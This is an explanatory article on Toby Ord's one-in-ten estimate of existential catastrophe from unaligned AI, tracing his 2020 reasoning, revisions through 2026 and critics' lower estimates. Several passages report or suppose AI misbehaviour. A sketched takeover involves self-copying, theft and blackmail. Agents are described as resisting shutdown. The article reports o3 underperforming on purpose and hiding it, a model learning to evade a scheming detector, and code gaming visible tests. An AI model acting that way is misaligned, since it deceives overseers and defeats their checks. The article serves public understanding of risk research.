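# Toby Ord's one-in-ten estimate of existential risk from AI: its reasoning, revisions and critics

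## What Ord estimated in 2020 and how he reached it

Toby Ord is a moral philosopher at Oxford University who studies dangers that could end human civilisation or permanently cripple it. In *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, published in Britain on 5 March 2020, he estimated about a one in ten chance that unaligned artificial intelligence would cause such a disaster within the next hundred years. An AI system is unaligned if its goals differ from what people want of it. Ord gave this danger a higher probability than any other in the book.

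Ord came to the subject mainly through ethics, though his first degree was in computer science. He created Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge money to effective charities, and helped to start effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. He has also advised the AI company Google DeepMind and the United Nations, according to Forethought's short biography, *Toby Ord*. Two days after the book appeared, the careers charity 80,000 Hours, of which he was a trustee, released a podcast interview with him by Rob Wiblin and Arden Koehler, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). The interview lasted more than three hours, but only about ten minutes were on AI, because the show had already covered it often. In that time Ord split his figure into two parts and explained his reasons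 for each.

Ord's one-in-ten estimate dates from roughly 2019, a little before the book came out. Publishers finalise a text long before they print it, and in *The Precipice Revisited*, written when the book had been out for almost four years, Ord described about five years of change in the risks. He has returned to the estimate several times since 2024.

### What the figure measures

Ord defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" on the Future of Life Institute podcast *The Precipice* (2020). An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. He uses "potential" to mean the futures still open to humanity, and in particular the value of the best ones it could realistically reach. Extinction would leave only a future without people. He said on Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021) that an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation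 or an inescapable totalitarian regime would also meet the definition.

Ord dates the catastrophe to the point of no return. For an asteroid, that is the last day on which people could still launch a mission to deflect it or start stockpiling enough food, which might be well before the impact. A loss of control over AI within the hundred years therefore counts even if the worst of the harm comes later.

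Ord's figure is for existential catastrophe, which includes outcomes that humans survive, but people often repeat it as the odds of human extinction. Wiblin introduced Ord's table that way in the interview, and the episode's summary has the same wording. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk." He doubted that even an AI that had gone badly wrong would want to kill everyone, because humans might be the most interesting thing within its reach. But he also counts it as an existential catastrophe if an AI keeps people alive for its own purposes, because they would have lost their say over the future.

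In the book, Ord never says exactly which kinds of AI disaster the one in ten covers, as MichaelA points out in a 2020 forum post, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. Ord concentrates on an AI system seizing control, which he finds the most plausible route. He also mentions people gradually handing over more power to AI systems, and the deliberate misuse of very powerful ones. If he left those two out of the estimate, his total for all AI risk should be higher than one in ten.

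### The table of estimates

The figure for AI is one line in a table of Ord's best guesses for the next hundred years.

| Source of existential risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made risks, such as dystopias and nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
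| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Total | 1 in 6 |

The table also includes asteroids, comets and exploding stars, at one in a million or less. Its entries add up to about 19%, or a little under 18% if one treats the risks as independent, so "one in six" is a round figure. AI makes up more than half of the total.

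Ord's total of one in six is a forecast of what will happen, so it includes humanity's likely response. He puts the risk at about one in three under business as usual, where people mostly keep ignoring these dangers while their technology grows more powerful. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably remove in time. He expects this because there will be warnings as the technologies mature, in the form of near misses and unmistakable signs of their power. He wondered aloud whether one in three should be the headline number, but kept one in six because business as usual is hard to define, whereas a probability normally just means one's best guess of how likely something is to happen.

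Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI assumes that governments and companies will do a fair amount about the problem, which matters when comparing it with other people's estimates. He would put the risk higher if they did nothing more. His one-in-three figure for that scenario covers all existential risks together, and in the AI part of the interview he gave no equivalent figure for AI alone.

### Fifty per cent times twenty per cent

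Ord's calculation fits on one line. He takes the chance that somebody builds AI more intelligent than humanity within the century (the first factor) and multiplies it by the chance that humanity loses control of its future if that happens (the second factor):

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

In the interview, he stated the second factor in terms of success, as an 80% chance that humanity would still be in charge after the transition.

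He based the first factor on surveys and his own knowledge of the field. He said the typical AI expert and the public both think there is about a 50% chance of smarter-than-human artificial general intelligence (AGI) this century. AGI is a system that matches or exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. He added that anyone with a wildly different number would need to explain it.

Ord named no survey in the interview, but he described one in the book, in a passage that the magazine Nautilus reprinted as *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020). It was a 2016 survey of leading AI researchers, which Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better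 and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years, which is the 2061 date Ord cites.

So the researchers gave a 50% chance by 2061 and a much higher chance for the whole century. *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a fuller account by AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, reports that respondents who were asked for dates gave median answers of a 50% chance within 40 years and a 90% chance within 100. Replacing 50% with 90% in Ord's calculation, with the second factor unchanged, gives a risk of 18%.

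The survey's other questions, by contrast, produced later dates. Some respondents were asked about the automation of every human occupation, which ought to come no later than machines that can do every task. Their median date for a 50% chance was 90 years off, and in the pooled forecast of Grace and colleagues it was 122 years. The form of the question also mattered. Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% said 40 years, while those asked for the probability within 40 years said 30%. Depending on the wording, the same survey supports a probability for the century of anywhere from somewhat under a half to nine in ten.

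Other surveys from those years lean towards the high end. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about a less capable kind of machine, and the median respondent gave a 90% chance that it would exist by 2075. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019, close to the time of the interview, in which machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance by 2060. Ord did not say which poll of the public he had in mind. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes one in which the non-experts' median date for a 50% chance was 2039, more than twenty years earlier than the experts'.

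Compared with all this, "about 50% this century" looks cautious. There is a case for some caution, since AI "more intelligent than humanity" is harder to achieve than machines that can do each job more cheaply than a person. The researchers in the 2016 survey gave only an even chance that vastly superhuman machines would follow within thirty years. Still, Ord's statement in the book that AGI is more likely than not within a century fits his source better than the "about 50%" he gave on the podcast.

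### Why one in five

Ord's argument for the second factor starts from the fact that humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, decide what happens on Earth. He attributes this to human intelligence, in a broad sense that includes the ability to communicate, learn and work together across generations. Humans would lose the one advantage that put them in charge if AI became more intelligent than they are. They might still keep control, but they would have to find another way to do it.

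Ord's other ground is that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, find the task extremely hard. His book explains the difficulty by considering an AI that learns by reinforcement, which acts to maximise a reward that its designers have specified or that it has learnt from examples. Human values are too complicated to write down as a reward, and nobody can yet infer them in full from behaviour. An agent with a slightly wrong reward would have reasons to gather resources and to prevent anyone from switching it off, because both would help it collect more reward. It would also have a reason to hide this until people could no longer stop it.

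Ord sketches one way such a system might win. It copies itself onto insecure computers around the world, steals money, and then pays, blackmails or persuades people to act for it, so it needs no robots. In the interview, he observed that Stalin and Hitler each began as one man and came to command a large share of the world's military power, mostly by getting other people to do things. Human criminals have already managed all the early steps over the internet. The later steps, from a very powerful criminal network to control of the world, are more speculative, and Ord calls the whole case speculative.

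Ord chose 20% by judgement, since none of this reasoning yields that specific figure. He said that he would start with "some kind of reasonable chance" of losing control, somewhere between 5% and 95%. With the first factor at 50%, that range would put the risk from AI between 2.5% and 47.5%.

The 2016 survey included a question close to the second factor. Assuming that machines able to do every task exist at some point, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that their long-run effect would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Ord quotes this in the book and finds it remarkable that researchers would think this of their own field's goal. His own figure is four times as high. He follows AI researchers in general on when the technology will arrive, but on how dangerous it will be, he gives more weight to the few who work on controlling it. They know the problem best, though they probably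 chose it because it already worried them, so their pessimism is weaker evidence than it would be from people without that leaning.

Koehler found even one in five hard to accept, since nobody wants this outcome and it could come about only through people's own actions, which they would presumably stop. Ord agreed that the risk would be lower if the danger were obvious, since hardly anyone would switch on a machine that was certain to ruin them. But he expected the arguments to stay uncertain, so some developers would put the risk at 50% and others at 2%, and those at 2% would go ahead under economic or military pressure. He cited nuclear weapons as a precedent for governments building something terrible because each had a strategic reason to. Shah (2020) highlights another reason from the book in *The Precipice we’re standing at*, a summary for AI safety researchers. The builders might gain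 enough personally to make the gamble worthwhile for themselves, though not for the world.

### Why he gave a number at all

Ord gave numerical estimates because, as he told Wiblin and colleagues, it would have been "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book on the subject in purely qualitative terms. A one-in-a-million risk can be "serious" enough to justify wearing a seat belt, so readers can't tell from that word alone whether an author means a risk of that size or one thousands of times larger. He kept his own guesses separate from the scientific figures in the book and did not think his few pages on each risk would compel anyone to share them. The guesses are meant to show the right order of magnitude. In the table's caption, he acknowledges that each could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means a range of about 3% to 30%.

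Koehler also asked why Ord, with so little evidence, did not start from a conservative guess and move away from it only on strong evidence. Ord recognised this as the habit of a certain kind of science, in which the starting probability is tiny and whoever proposes something radical has to prove it. He thought it useful for keeping false alarms out of the journals but rejected it as a way of forming beliefs: "You should take a realistic stance on everything." He described his own method as ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which starts with a prior, an initial probability based on one's general impressions, and revises it as evidence comes in. This is a fair answer to someone who wants to start near zero, but it does not establish where to start instead. Ord admitted that with evidence this thin, people who start with different priors will not all end up at the same number.

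Koehler had noticed that Ord's estimates rise as the dangers become less familiar, and Ord agreed that the connection was strong. Humanity has survived some 2,000 centuries of asteroids and volcanoes, which shows that natural risks are low, but it has no such record for AI. Ord's 10% is an average over a broad range of possible values, so a small amount of new evidence could shift it a long way. For example, someone who thought the true risk was equally likely to be 1% or 19% would estimate 10%, and a single discovery that settled the matter would move that estimate to 1% or 19%.

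Ord was also relaxed about people who put the risk at 2%. He said this was "not all that different" from 10%, because in such an uncertain area it takes little evidence to move someone by a factor of five, and much the same precautions make sense at either figure. But he had just agreed with Wiblin that 95% confidence that humanity would keep control would be a strong claim, though not an unreasonable one. With the first factor at 50%, a total of 2% requires 96% confidence, so the two remarks are in slight tension. Shah was franker about how imprecise such estimates are. He had once arrived at one in ten himself, on a somewhat different question, and thought the roundness of the number had probably played a big part. On a question this complex, he did not trust himself to tell one in five from one in twenty.

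Ord's last concession was that he would worry much less about a system that only answered questions, however intelligent, provided that nobody was able or willing to turn it into an agent, meaning a system that pursues its own goals in the world. A system that only answered questions would not be remotely like a rival species, and we could no longer learn much from comparing its arrival with humanity's rise over the other animals.

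## How Ord has revisited the figure since 2024

Soon after Ord finished his book, AI research turned to systems rather like the question-answering systems he had said would worry him less. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word in human writing, and in its basic form it replies to prompts without pursuing goals in the world. Since 2024, Ord has discussed several times how this shift affects his estimate, but so far he has not replaced the one in ten with a new number.

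### A mixed picture in 2024

Ord reviewed the risks on 4 February 2024, in a talk at an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. He judged that the risk from climate change had gone down and the risk from nuclear war had gone up. For AI, he found that much had changed, but in no clear overall direction. He declined to give new numbers, though he knew his listeners wanted them, because he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had moved that far. Anything between roughly 3% and 30% rounds to one in ten this way, so the risk from AI could have doubled or halved without his changing the figure.

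Much of his reasoning concerned the kind of system companies were building. In 2019 the leading candidates for AGI were game-players such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learnt by reinforcement to win whatever its opponent did. The book's story of an AI takeover, which Ord took from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about agents of that sort and does not directly apply to language models. Ord expected people to make powerful agents out of language models, but thought they would not have to. A company might build a safe AGI that was not an agent and use it to help control later agents, or governments might outlaw advanced agents and keep the benefits of other AI.

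Language models also eased the book's problem of how to get human values into a machine. Game-playing systems learn nothing about those values, but a language model is trained on something like a trillion words, including many novels in which the narrator or another character judges how people treat each other. Ord thought this left a different problem, that of making the system care about what it had learned.

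Ord also complained that language models need so much computing power that the AI labs, once rather academic, had come to depend on large corporations that wanted products quickly. In early 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, to take business from Google. The chatbot threatened revenge on a journalist who had written about it unfavourably, and threatened to kill a researcher in AI ethics. Ord thought it was playing a character who talks like that and was not really trying to hurt anyone. He was more worried by the commercial response. Google merged its two AI labs and had them build larger models and put them into products immediately. He feared that companies that understood the danger less well than the labs did would push for riskier releases, resist regulation, and make it harder for a lab to stop if its own system began to look dangerous.

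Governance, however, had improved faster than he had expected. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, warned of existential risk, and they and many others in the field signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. President Biden signed an order on the safety of the most advanced systems, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at a summit in Britain, and the American and British governments set up AI safety institutes. All this happened within sixteen months and gave the subject a respectability it had never had, but none of it stopped an American or British company from building a more capable system.

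### Unsure in 2025

In a May 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked Ord whether his one-in-ten estimate had gone up or down. "I'm not sure," Ord replied, adding that most of the other risks were easier to judge. He again counted it as good news that language models imitate human values and reasoning and are not agents by default. He named racing as a bad development, and said there was now evidence that the companies would cut corners to win. He did not mention governance, which he had counted as good news the year before.

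Ord called the two features "real gifts" because they came with the easiest way of building a capable system, and nobody had steered towards them for the sake of safety. He thought that such accidents had done more to determine how safe people are than any deliberate effort had. They are a slightly uncomfortable basis for a lower estimate, since developers can drop these features when another design is more convenient.

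The interview was mostly about another such accident. Companies had found that training ever larger models brought disappointing returns, so they were putting more computing power into inference, letting a finished model work for longer on each task. Ord reckons that replacing a tenfold increase in training with extra inference makes each use of the model cost ten times as much. If a transformative system needed two more hundredfold jumps, like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and both came from inference, each task would cost 10,000 times as much. A system that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour.

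Wiblin found this somewhat reassuring, because the first superhuman systems might be too expensive to run in the numbers a takeover would need, and researchers could study them for some years before they became cheap. Ord agreed but expected the price to fall, as computing prices usually do.

### Agents again

In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a November episode of the podcast Within Reason, Ord said that language models were losing one of their safety advantages as new training made them "more like agents again", a change he found sad as well as unsafe. He explained that a model trained only to predict the next word has no aims. When developers then reward it for replies that people rate highly, it begins to aim at approval, though it thinks only one move ahead. More recently, developers had added full reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check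 the answer and the model can try repeatedly. Models with this training often reason about how somebody will mark their work, and some wrote programs that passed the tests they could see and did nothing else.

He gave two examples of where this leads. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, examined an OpenAI model called o3. In some tests the model read that it would not be released if it did too well at a certain task, so it did badly on purpose and wrote in its private reasoning that it should hide this. In another experiment, as Ord described it, OpenAI trained a model against a detector of such scheming. By the end the detector found nothing, but the model was still scheming and had only learnt to avoid detection. The models in these experiments were not powerful enough to do much harm, but the results are evidence on a question Ord had left open in 2024, whether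 a system that knows what people value will act on it.

One more piece of luck to set against them was that the models do much of their reasoning in plain English, so researchers can read it. Ord said this would have astonished him in 2020, and that safety researchers had not brought it about.

Ord was more willing to call the danger from AI serious than he had been in *The Precipice*, where he wrote that the case for it was the most speculative of any major risk he covered. He now thought it less speculative, though some very able people in AI still considered the danger overblown. He thought AI accounted for the largest share of existential risk this decade, but gave no figure. He also described four ways the danger could arise: an AI takes over, a person uses AI to take over, AI helps someone make something like an engineered virus, or AI systems out-earn people until the systems hold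 most wealth and power. He did not know which was the most dangerous.

### Broad timelines and self-improvement in 2026

Ord's most precise recent numbers are about when advanced AI will arrive. In March 2026 he published an essay arguing for "broad timelines", which means spreading expectations over a wide range of years instead of picking a short or long forecast. He developed the argument in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded on 2 July 2026. Experts from several fields still disagree about the timing, and each knows things the others do not, so anyone with a narrow range has to dismiss many well-informed people. Most forecasters who set out their own uncertainty in full also have very wide ranges.

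Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that at least doubles the pace of science and technology. His median date is 2038, and he puts the chance within the next five years at about 20%. His 80% interval runs from about three years to 100 years or more, with a 10% chance that it comes sooner and a 10% chance that it comes later.

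Ord gave several reasons why transformative AI might take a long time to arrive. Models keep mastering new benchmarks, but nobody knows how many more they must master before they become transformative. Some of the recent growth in computing power came from increased investment and from chip factories switching existing production lines to AI, and neither can continue forever. Governments might also decide to prevent such systems from being built. Ord includes that possibility in his forecast because he wants to predict when the systems will exist rather than when they could be built.

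The interview began with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI. Wiblin asked whether it would set off an intelligence explosion, a very rapid rise in what AI can do. Ord said no, then softened this to unlikely but credible. AI had sped up programming, he said, but researchers also have to decide what to try, and sometimes have to come up with the kind of idea that the whole field produces about once a decade. He had seen little evidence that AI could do either. Even if AI could replace every researcher, progress might level off as the systems became harder to improve.

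He thought self-improvement dangerous even without an explosion, for four reasons:

- It would probably speed up the growth of AI's abilities more than it sped up alignment research or regulation, so people would meet each new level less prepared.
- A misaligned system that was designing its successor would have a motive to pass on its own goals.
- Society would skip the intermediate versions from which it usually learns. Cars were slow and rare for years before they were fast and everywhere.
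- The company that got there first might turn a lead of one year into something like five, which makes racing more attractive and concentrates power in the winner.

Even so, Ord considered the process that companies now describe somewhat safer than the one Yudkowsky imagined around 2000, in which a program would rewrite itself overnight and nobody could step in. In the companies' version, thousands of people still work alongside the AI and can watch what happens and correct it.

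Ord's remedy is a moratorium on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at every kind of thinking. He signed the 2023 open letter that asked for a pause of at least six months, and later signed a call for a moratorium. He prefers the term "moratorium" because, unlike a pause, it would stay in place until people decided to lift it. He would want at least half of humanity to favour lifting it before that happened. He believes that the United States and China could agree to a moratorium and check on each other. Each might, for example, bring a million AI chips to Geneva, where the two sides would test each other's chips and then destroy them all.

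While making this case, Ord used the example of a 1% risk of extinction to show how small a risk would justify an enormous effort. A 1% risk would mean 80 million deaths in expectation, which he compared with the Second World War. He did not mean the 1% as a new, lower estimate of the actual risk.

### Redoing the sum

Ord has not publicly rerun his 2020 calculation with his 2026 dates, so the arithmetic below is not his. If there is a one in ten chance that transformative AI takes more than a century, the chance that it arrives within a century is about 90%.

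| | First factor: such AI arrives | Second factor: humanity then loses control | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's 2020 account | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 2026 dates, second factor unchanged | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| 2026 dates, total unchanged | 90% | 11% | 10% |

So if Ord still puts humanity's chance of losing control of such AI at one in five, his overall estimate should be nearer one in five than one in ten. If he still holds the overall estimate of one in ten, he must now think the chance of losing control has fallen from 20% to 11%. He has not said either. His remarks "mixed" and "I'm not sure" are compatible with two large changes that roughly cancel out, and also with a total that has risen to 18%, which would still round to one in ten by the rule he gave in 2024.

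Ord used different thresholds in 2020 and 2026, which complicates the comparison. The 2020 threshold was AI more intelligent than humanity, while the 2026 threshold was AI that could take over and was already transforming science. A very intelligent system that was too expensive to run in many copies might meet the first threshold but not the second. If so, the first factor would be even higher than 90% under the old definition. The new definition also makes a low second factor harder to defend, because it excludes systems too weak to seize control.

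The arrival date also affects the second factor, because Ord says people are least prepared if transformative AI comes soon. If the old one-in-five chance of losing control holds for the 20% chance of arrival within five years, early arrival alone contributes 4 percentage points of risk. To keep the total at 10%, the chance of losing control after a later arrival would have to be under 9%. That is conceivable, given decades to prepare and perhaps a treaty, but it is much more hopeful than anything he said in 2020.

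### Did language models level off?

In 2024 Ord suggested that language models could level off near human ability, which might have justified a lower second factor. AlphaZero and similar systems went straight past the human level because they learnt by playing against themselves. A language model learns to produce what a person would have written, and it could do that perfectly without being cleverer than people. Ord said only that the models might not exceed the best humans "without some new approach", and if one came along, he thought progress might then be slower.

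Ord said on *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* that reinforcement learning was taking models past the human level on particular tasks in coding and mathematics. In his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he recalled that models went from a couple of per cent on a well-known American mathematics competition in late 2024 to near-perfect scores by the end of 2025. An OpenAI model then disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Ord was impressed because mathematicians had spent real time on the problem and the model solved it by connecting two areas that nobody had linked. But he noted that this was a disproof and not a theorem, and he said automated proof was only just beginning.

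That was in July, and by the autumn AI systems had proved conjectures that had been open for decades, so AI's ability in mathematics does not plateau at the level of the best humans. This does not quite refute what Ord said in 2024, because he qualified it, but it removes the reassurance he drew from it for any subject in which a computer can check the answer.

Ord still has doubts about AI's abilities beyond proving theorems. He thinks that choosing good questions and inventing new branches of mathematics are higher skills, and he said that AI had not yet shown them, though it might soon. The autumn's proofs don't show whether it has these skills, because people had posed the questions. He also sees no clear route to superhuman ability in tasks where answers are hard to check. For example, an AI learning to run a café by trial and error might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Most of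 the skills in his takeover scenario, such as winning people over and directing a large organisation, also involve results that are hard to check, so success in mathematics is less direct evidence about the risk than equal success in those skills would be.

### Do warnings bring a response?

Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risks is half his business-as-usual figure because it assumes that people will notice near misses and act on them. Covid tested that assumption before AI did. Ord reported in 2024 that countries united for a few months and then divided along the usual political lines. Specialists had expected a burst of spending on defences against the next pandemic, followed by neglect, but even the burst didn't happen. Spending was disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States.

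Two years later he drew a more hopeful lesson from the same pandemic. He told 80,000 Hours that he had followed the early figures closely and cancelled his American book tour, and that two weeks later anyone could see he had to. He expects that if AI improves gradually, people will similarly at some point see systems that can almost take over the world, and will fear for their children without needing a subtle argument.

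Ord is right about both, but they are different kinds of response. People acted quickly against a disease that was already killing them but did little about the next one. Responding to AI is more like preparing for the next pandemic, because people have to act before the point of no return, when most of the harm is still to come. His discouraging observation from 2024 is therefore the more relevant of the two.

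The Bing chatbot's threats in 2023 were a warning about AI, after which Microsoft toned the chatbot down and Google sped up its own AI work. The scientists' statements and the British summit came the same year. Ord traces the public's alarm to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 as well as Bing, so the impressive behaviour may have contributed as much as the threatening behaviour. OpenAI took a useful but voluntary precaution by saying that it would not train its models to make their private reasoning look better, since that would teach them to hide it. In November 2025 Ord still thought that Washington was not seriously trying for a deal with China, and the first law he wanted was one requiring the leading companies to disclose what their new models were doing. In July 2026 he said that the effort going into avoiding the danger was "not remotely commensurate" with the stakes.

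Ord admits he does not know whether the danger will become obvious enough in time. His expectations here all depend on gradual progress, and rapid self-improvement could take AI from impressive to uncontrollable without passing through the stage that would have alarmed people.

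## The case that one in ten is too high, or should not be stated

Some of Ord's critics also assign a probability to the risk, but a much lower one. They mostly disagree with his second factor, the one in five chance that humanity loses control of its future once AI more intelligent than people exists. Other critics object to anyone putting a number on the risk.

### Four steps to one in 2,000

James Fodor (2020), in *Critical review of 'The Precipice'*, broke the risk from AI into four steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them. He got 0.05%, or one in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's figure. Fodor also challenged the book's broader argument that humanity is living through a short period of risk too high to survive for many centuries. Ord attributes most of that risk to AI and engineered pandemics, so if he has greatly overestimated both, the present century may not be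 a precipice.

Fodor's first step is that AI able to outperform people at essentially everything arrives within a century, which is close to Ord's first factor. He distrusts the surveys behind that factor because AI researchers badly overestimated their field in the 1950s and again in the 1980s, and because their training is in building particular kinds of software, which teaches them little about technological trends or about what it takes to lead a country or write a novel. Fodor also saw serious theoretical limits in deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI. Its networks were easy to fool, needed enormous amounts of data and carried little of what they had learnt from one task to another. He still put the chance of AI outperforming people this broadly within a century at about 50%, as Ord did. Their estimates therefore differ only in the second factor, which Ord puts at 20% and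 Fodor, in effect, at 0.1%.

This is fortunate for Fodor, because his doubts about deep learning have held up badly. A single language model can now write software, discuss the law and prove theorems, though it still learns from far more text than any person could read.

The second step is that the AI gains the power to take over. Fodor argues that intelligence alone does not bring power. Human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, but human power has grown enormously because people learnt to cooperate on a larger scale and to build on what earlier generations knew. Fodor replies that Ord's examples, Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan, were not among the great minds of their time and mostly took over existing institutions. He thinks an AI without a body would struggle to inspire the loyalty and fear they relied on, and that its human helpers might turn on it.

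Part of this dispute is about the word "intelligence", which Ord uses broadly enough to include communication and cooperation. Shah, who had summarised the book for AI safety researchers, made much the same point in a comment on the essay, suggesting that the question is whether AI could surpass people at whatever mental abilities do let someone dominate the world. But Fodor is right that seizing an institution also depends on how everyone else reacts, and knowing the AI's abilities is not enough to predict that.

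The third step is that the AI has a reason to take over. Fodor points out that Ord's argument assumes a system that maximises a reward, whereas people often settle for what is good enough, follow habits or avoid risks, and an AI might do the same. He also thought researchers would probably simulate a whole human brain before they built AGI by other means, and could then raise it like a child to share human values. Companies built language models instead, though these are now becoming more like the agents in Ord's scenario.

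Finally, the takeover has to kill everyone or last forever. Fodor accuses Ord of treating a superintelligent system as a passive tool that follows its original program forever. If its values can change, as people's do, the takeover need not be permanent. Shah thought there was less than a 1% chance that an AI misaligned enough to subjugate humanity would later drift into freeing it.

| Step | Ord's factor | Fodor | Shah's reply |
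|---|---|---|---|
| Such AI arrives within a century | First | 50% | 80% |
| It has the power to take over | Second | 10% | 5% |
| It has a reason to | Second | 10% | 30% |
| The result is fatal or permanent | Second | 10% | 99% |
| All four | | 0.05% | 1.2% |

Shah gave the second step only 5% because he expected many AI systems to exist side by side, with no single one able to overpower everybody. He said he would have chosen a different chain, because he was more worried that a large share of the world's AI systems would want power and coordinate to take it. He gave that about 10%, in place of the two middle steps, which raised his total from 1.2% to 8%. A chain like Fodor's may therefore give a low estimate only because it leaves out the more likely route to disaster.

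Fodor's complaint about method is harder to answer. He says his own numbers deserve little trust, but he shows readers where he uses each one. Ord wrote more than 400 pages without explaining how he reached his estimate. The 50% and 20% Ord gave on the podcast partly answer the complaint, but he never broke the 20% down further.

### Garfinkel and the classic arguments

Ben Garfinkel, who like Ord worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, believed that the danger from AI deserved a great deal of work. In 2020 he nevertheless put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 0.1% to 1%, between a hundredth and a tenth of Ord's estimate. Ord's figure for AI was the only one in his table that Garfinkel seriously disagreed with. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that year, Garfinkel had reexamined the classic arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, on which Ord's chapter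 draws heavily, and found them weaker than their influence would suggest.

One weakness of the classic arguments for AI risk is that they tend to assume AI will jump from unremarkable to overwhelming, leaving no intermediate versions to practise on. Garfinkel expected smoother progress, with time to notice problems and fix them. Language models have mostly developed as he expected. Companies released a long series of them, each somewhat better than the last, and researchers found models behaving deceptively while they were still too weak to do much harm. But a sudden jump could still happen if AI begins to improve itself quickly.

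He also objected that the classic arguments treat a system's abilities and goals as separate, as if engineers would first build a very capable machine and then give it goals. In machine learning, the same training shapes both. If a cleaning robot throws out its owner's letters, its makers have to correct that before anyone will buy it. This fits language models well, since developers had to make them helpful to sell them. But OpenAI's o3 understood what its testers wanted well enough to deceive them, so understanding what people want does not guarantee good behaviour.

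Garfinkel's remaining objection was to the claim that almost any goal would give a very capable agent a reason to seek power. Engineers do not choose designs at random, so a fact about most possible designs is weak evidence about the ones they will build. His logic still holds, but the evidence for the claim is no longer only theoretical. In an artificial test, o3 protected its own prospects by deceiving its testers, roughly as the theory predicts.

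These objections weaken the argument for a high figure more than they establish a low one. Someone who rejects the classic arguments returns to whatever risk they would otherwise have assigned to a very powerful new technology, and Garfinkel's own estimate of that risk covers a tenfold range.

### What the forecasters thought in 2022

Garfinkel and Fodor each gave their own opinion. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, collected forecasts from 169 people in a tournament on threats to humanity. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) describes it as one of the most detailed exercises of its kind. Somewhat more than half of the participants were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests about politics and economics, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate or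 existential risk in general. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to change each other's minds.

The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert said 3%, and the median expert on existential risk in general said 4.75%. Months of argument did little to bring the groups' estimates closer, and in nearly every group individual answers ranged from zero to about 75%.

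All three medians are below Ord's 10%, but they cover only extinction, and his estimate was broader. The organisers also asked about the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a few years. The superforecasters' median was about 2% and the AI experts' was 12%. This question also differs from Ord's, because humanity could recover from such a loss. The superforecasters clearly thought the danger smaller than Ord did, but the AI experts may not have disagreed with him much.

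The institute has since scored the predictions that can now be checked, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by the end of that year, and the experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on several standard tests of AI, the superforecasters again by more. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate.

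The Olympiad result justifies a higher figure than the superforecasters' 0.38%, but it doesn't show how much higher. They underestimated how fast AI would improve, which mainly affects the first factor. Suppose the median superforecaster had thought there was a 50% chance of dangerously capable AI by 2100. Raising that to 100% would only double the risk of extinction, from 0.38% to 0.76%. This correction alone would raise the risk to 10% only if the starting chance of such AI by 2100 had been less than 4%. An earlier arrival also leaves people less time to prepare, which raises the second factor, but nobody has scored a forecast of that.

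### The case against any number

Since September 2026 the dispute has been about a different estimate, by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that month that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Several writers replied that nobody should quote such a figure, which people in AI call a p(doom), short for "probability of doom".

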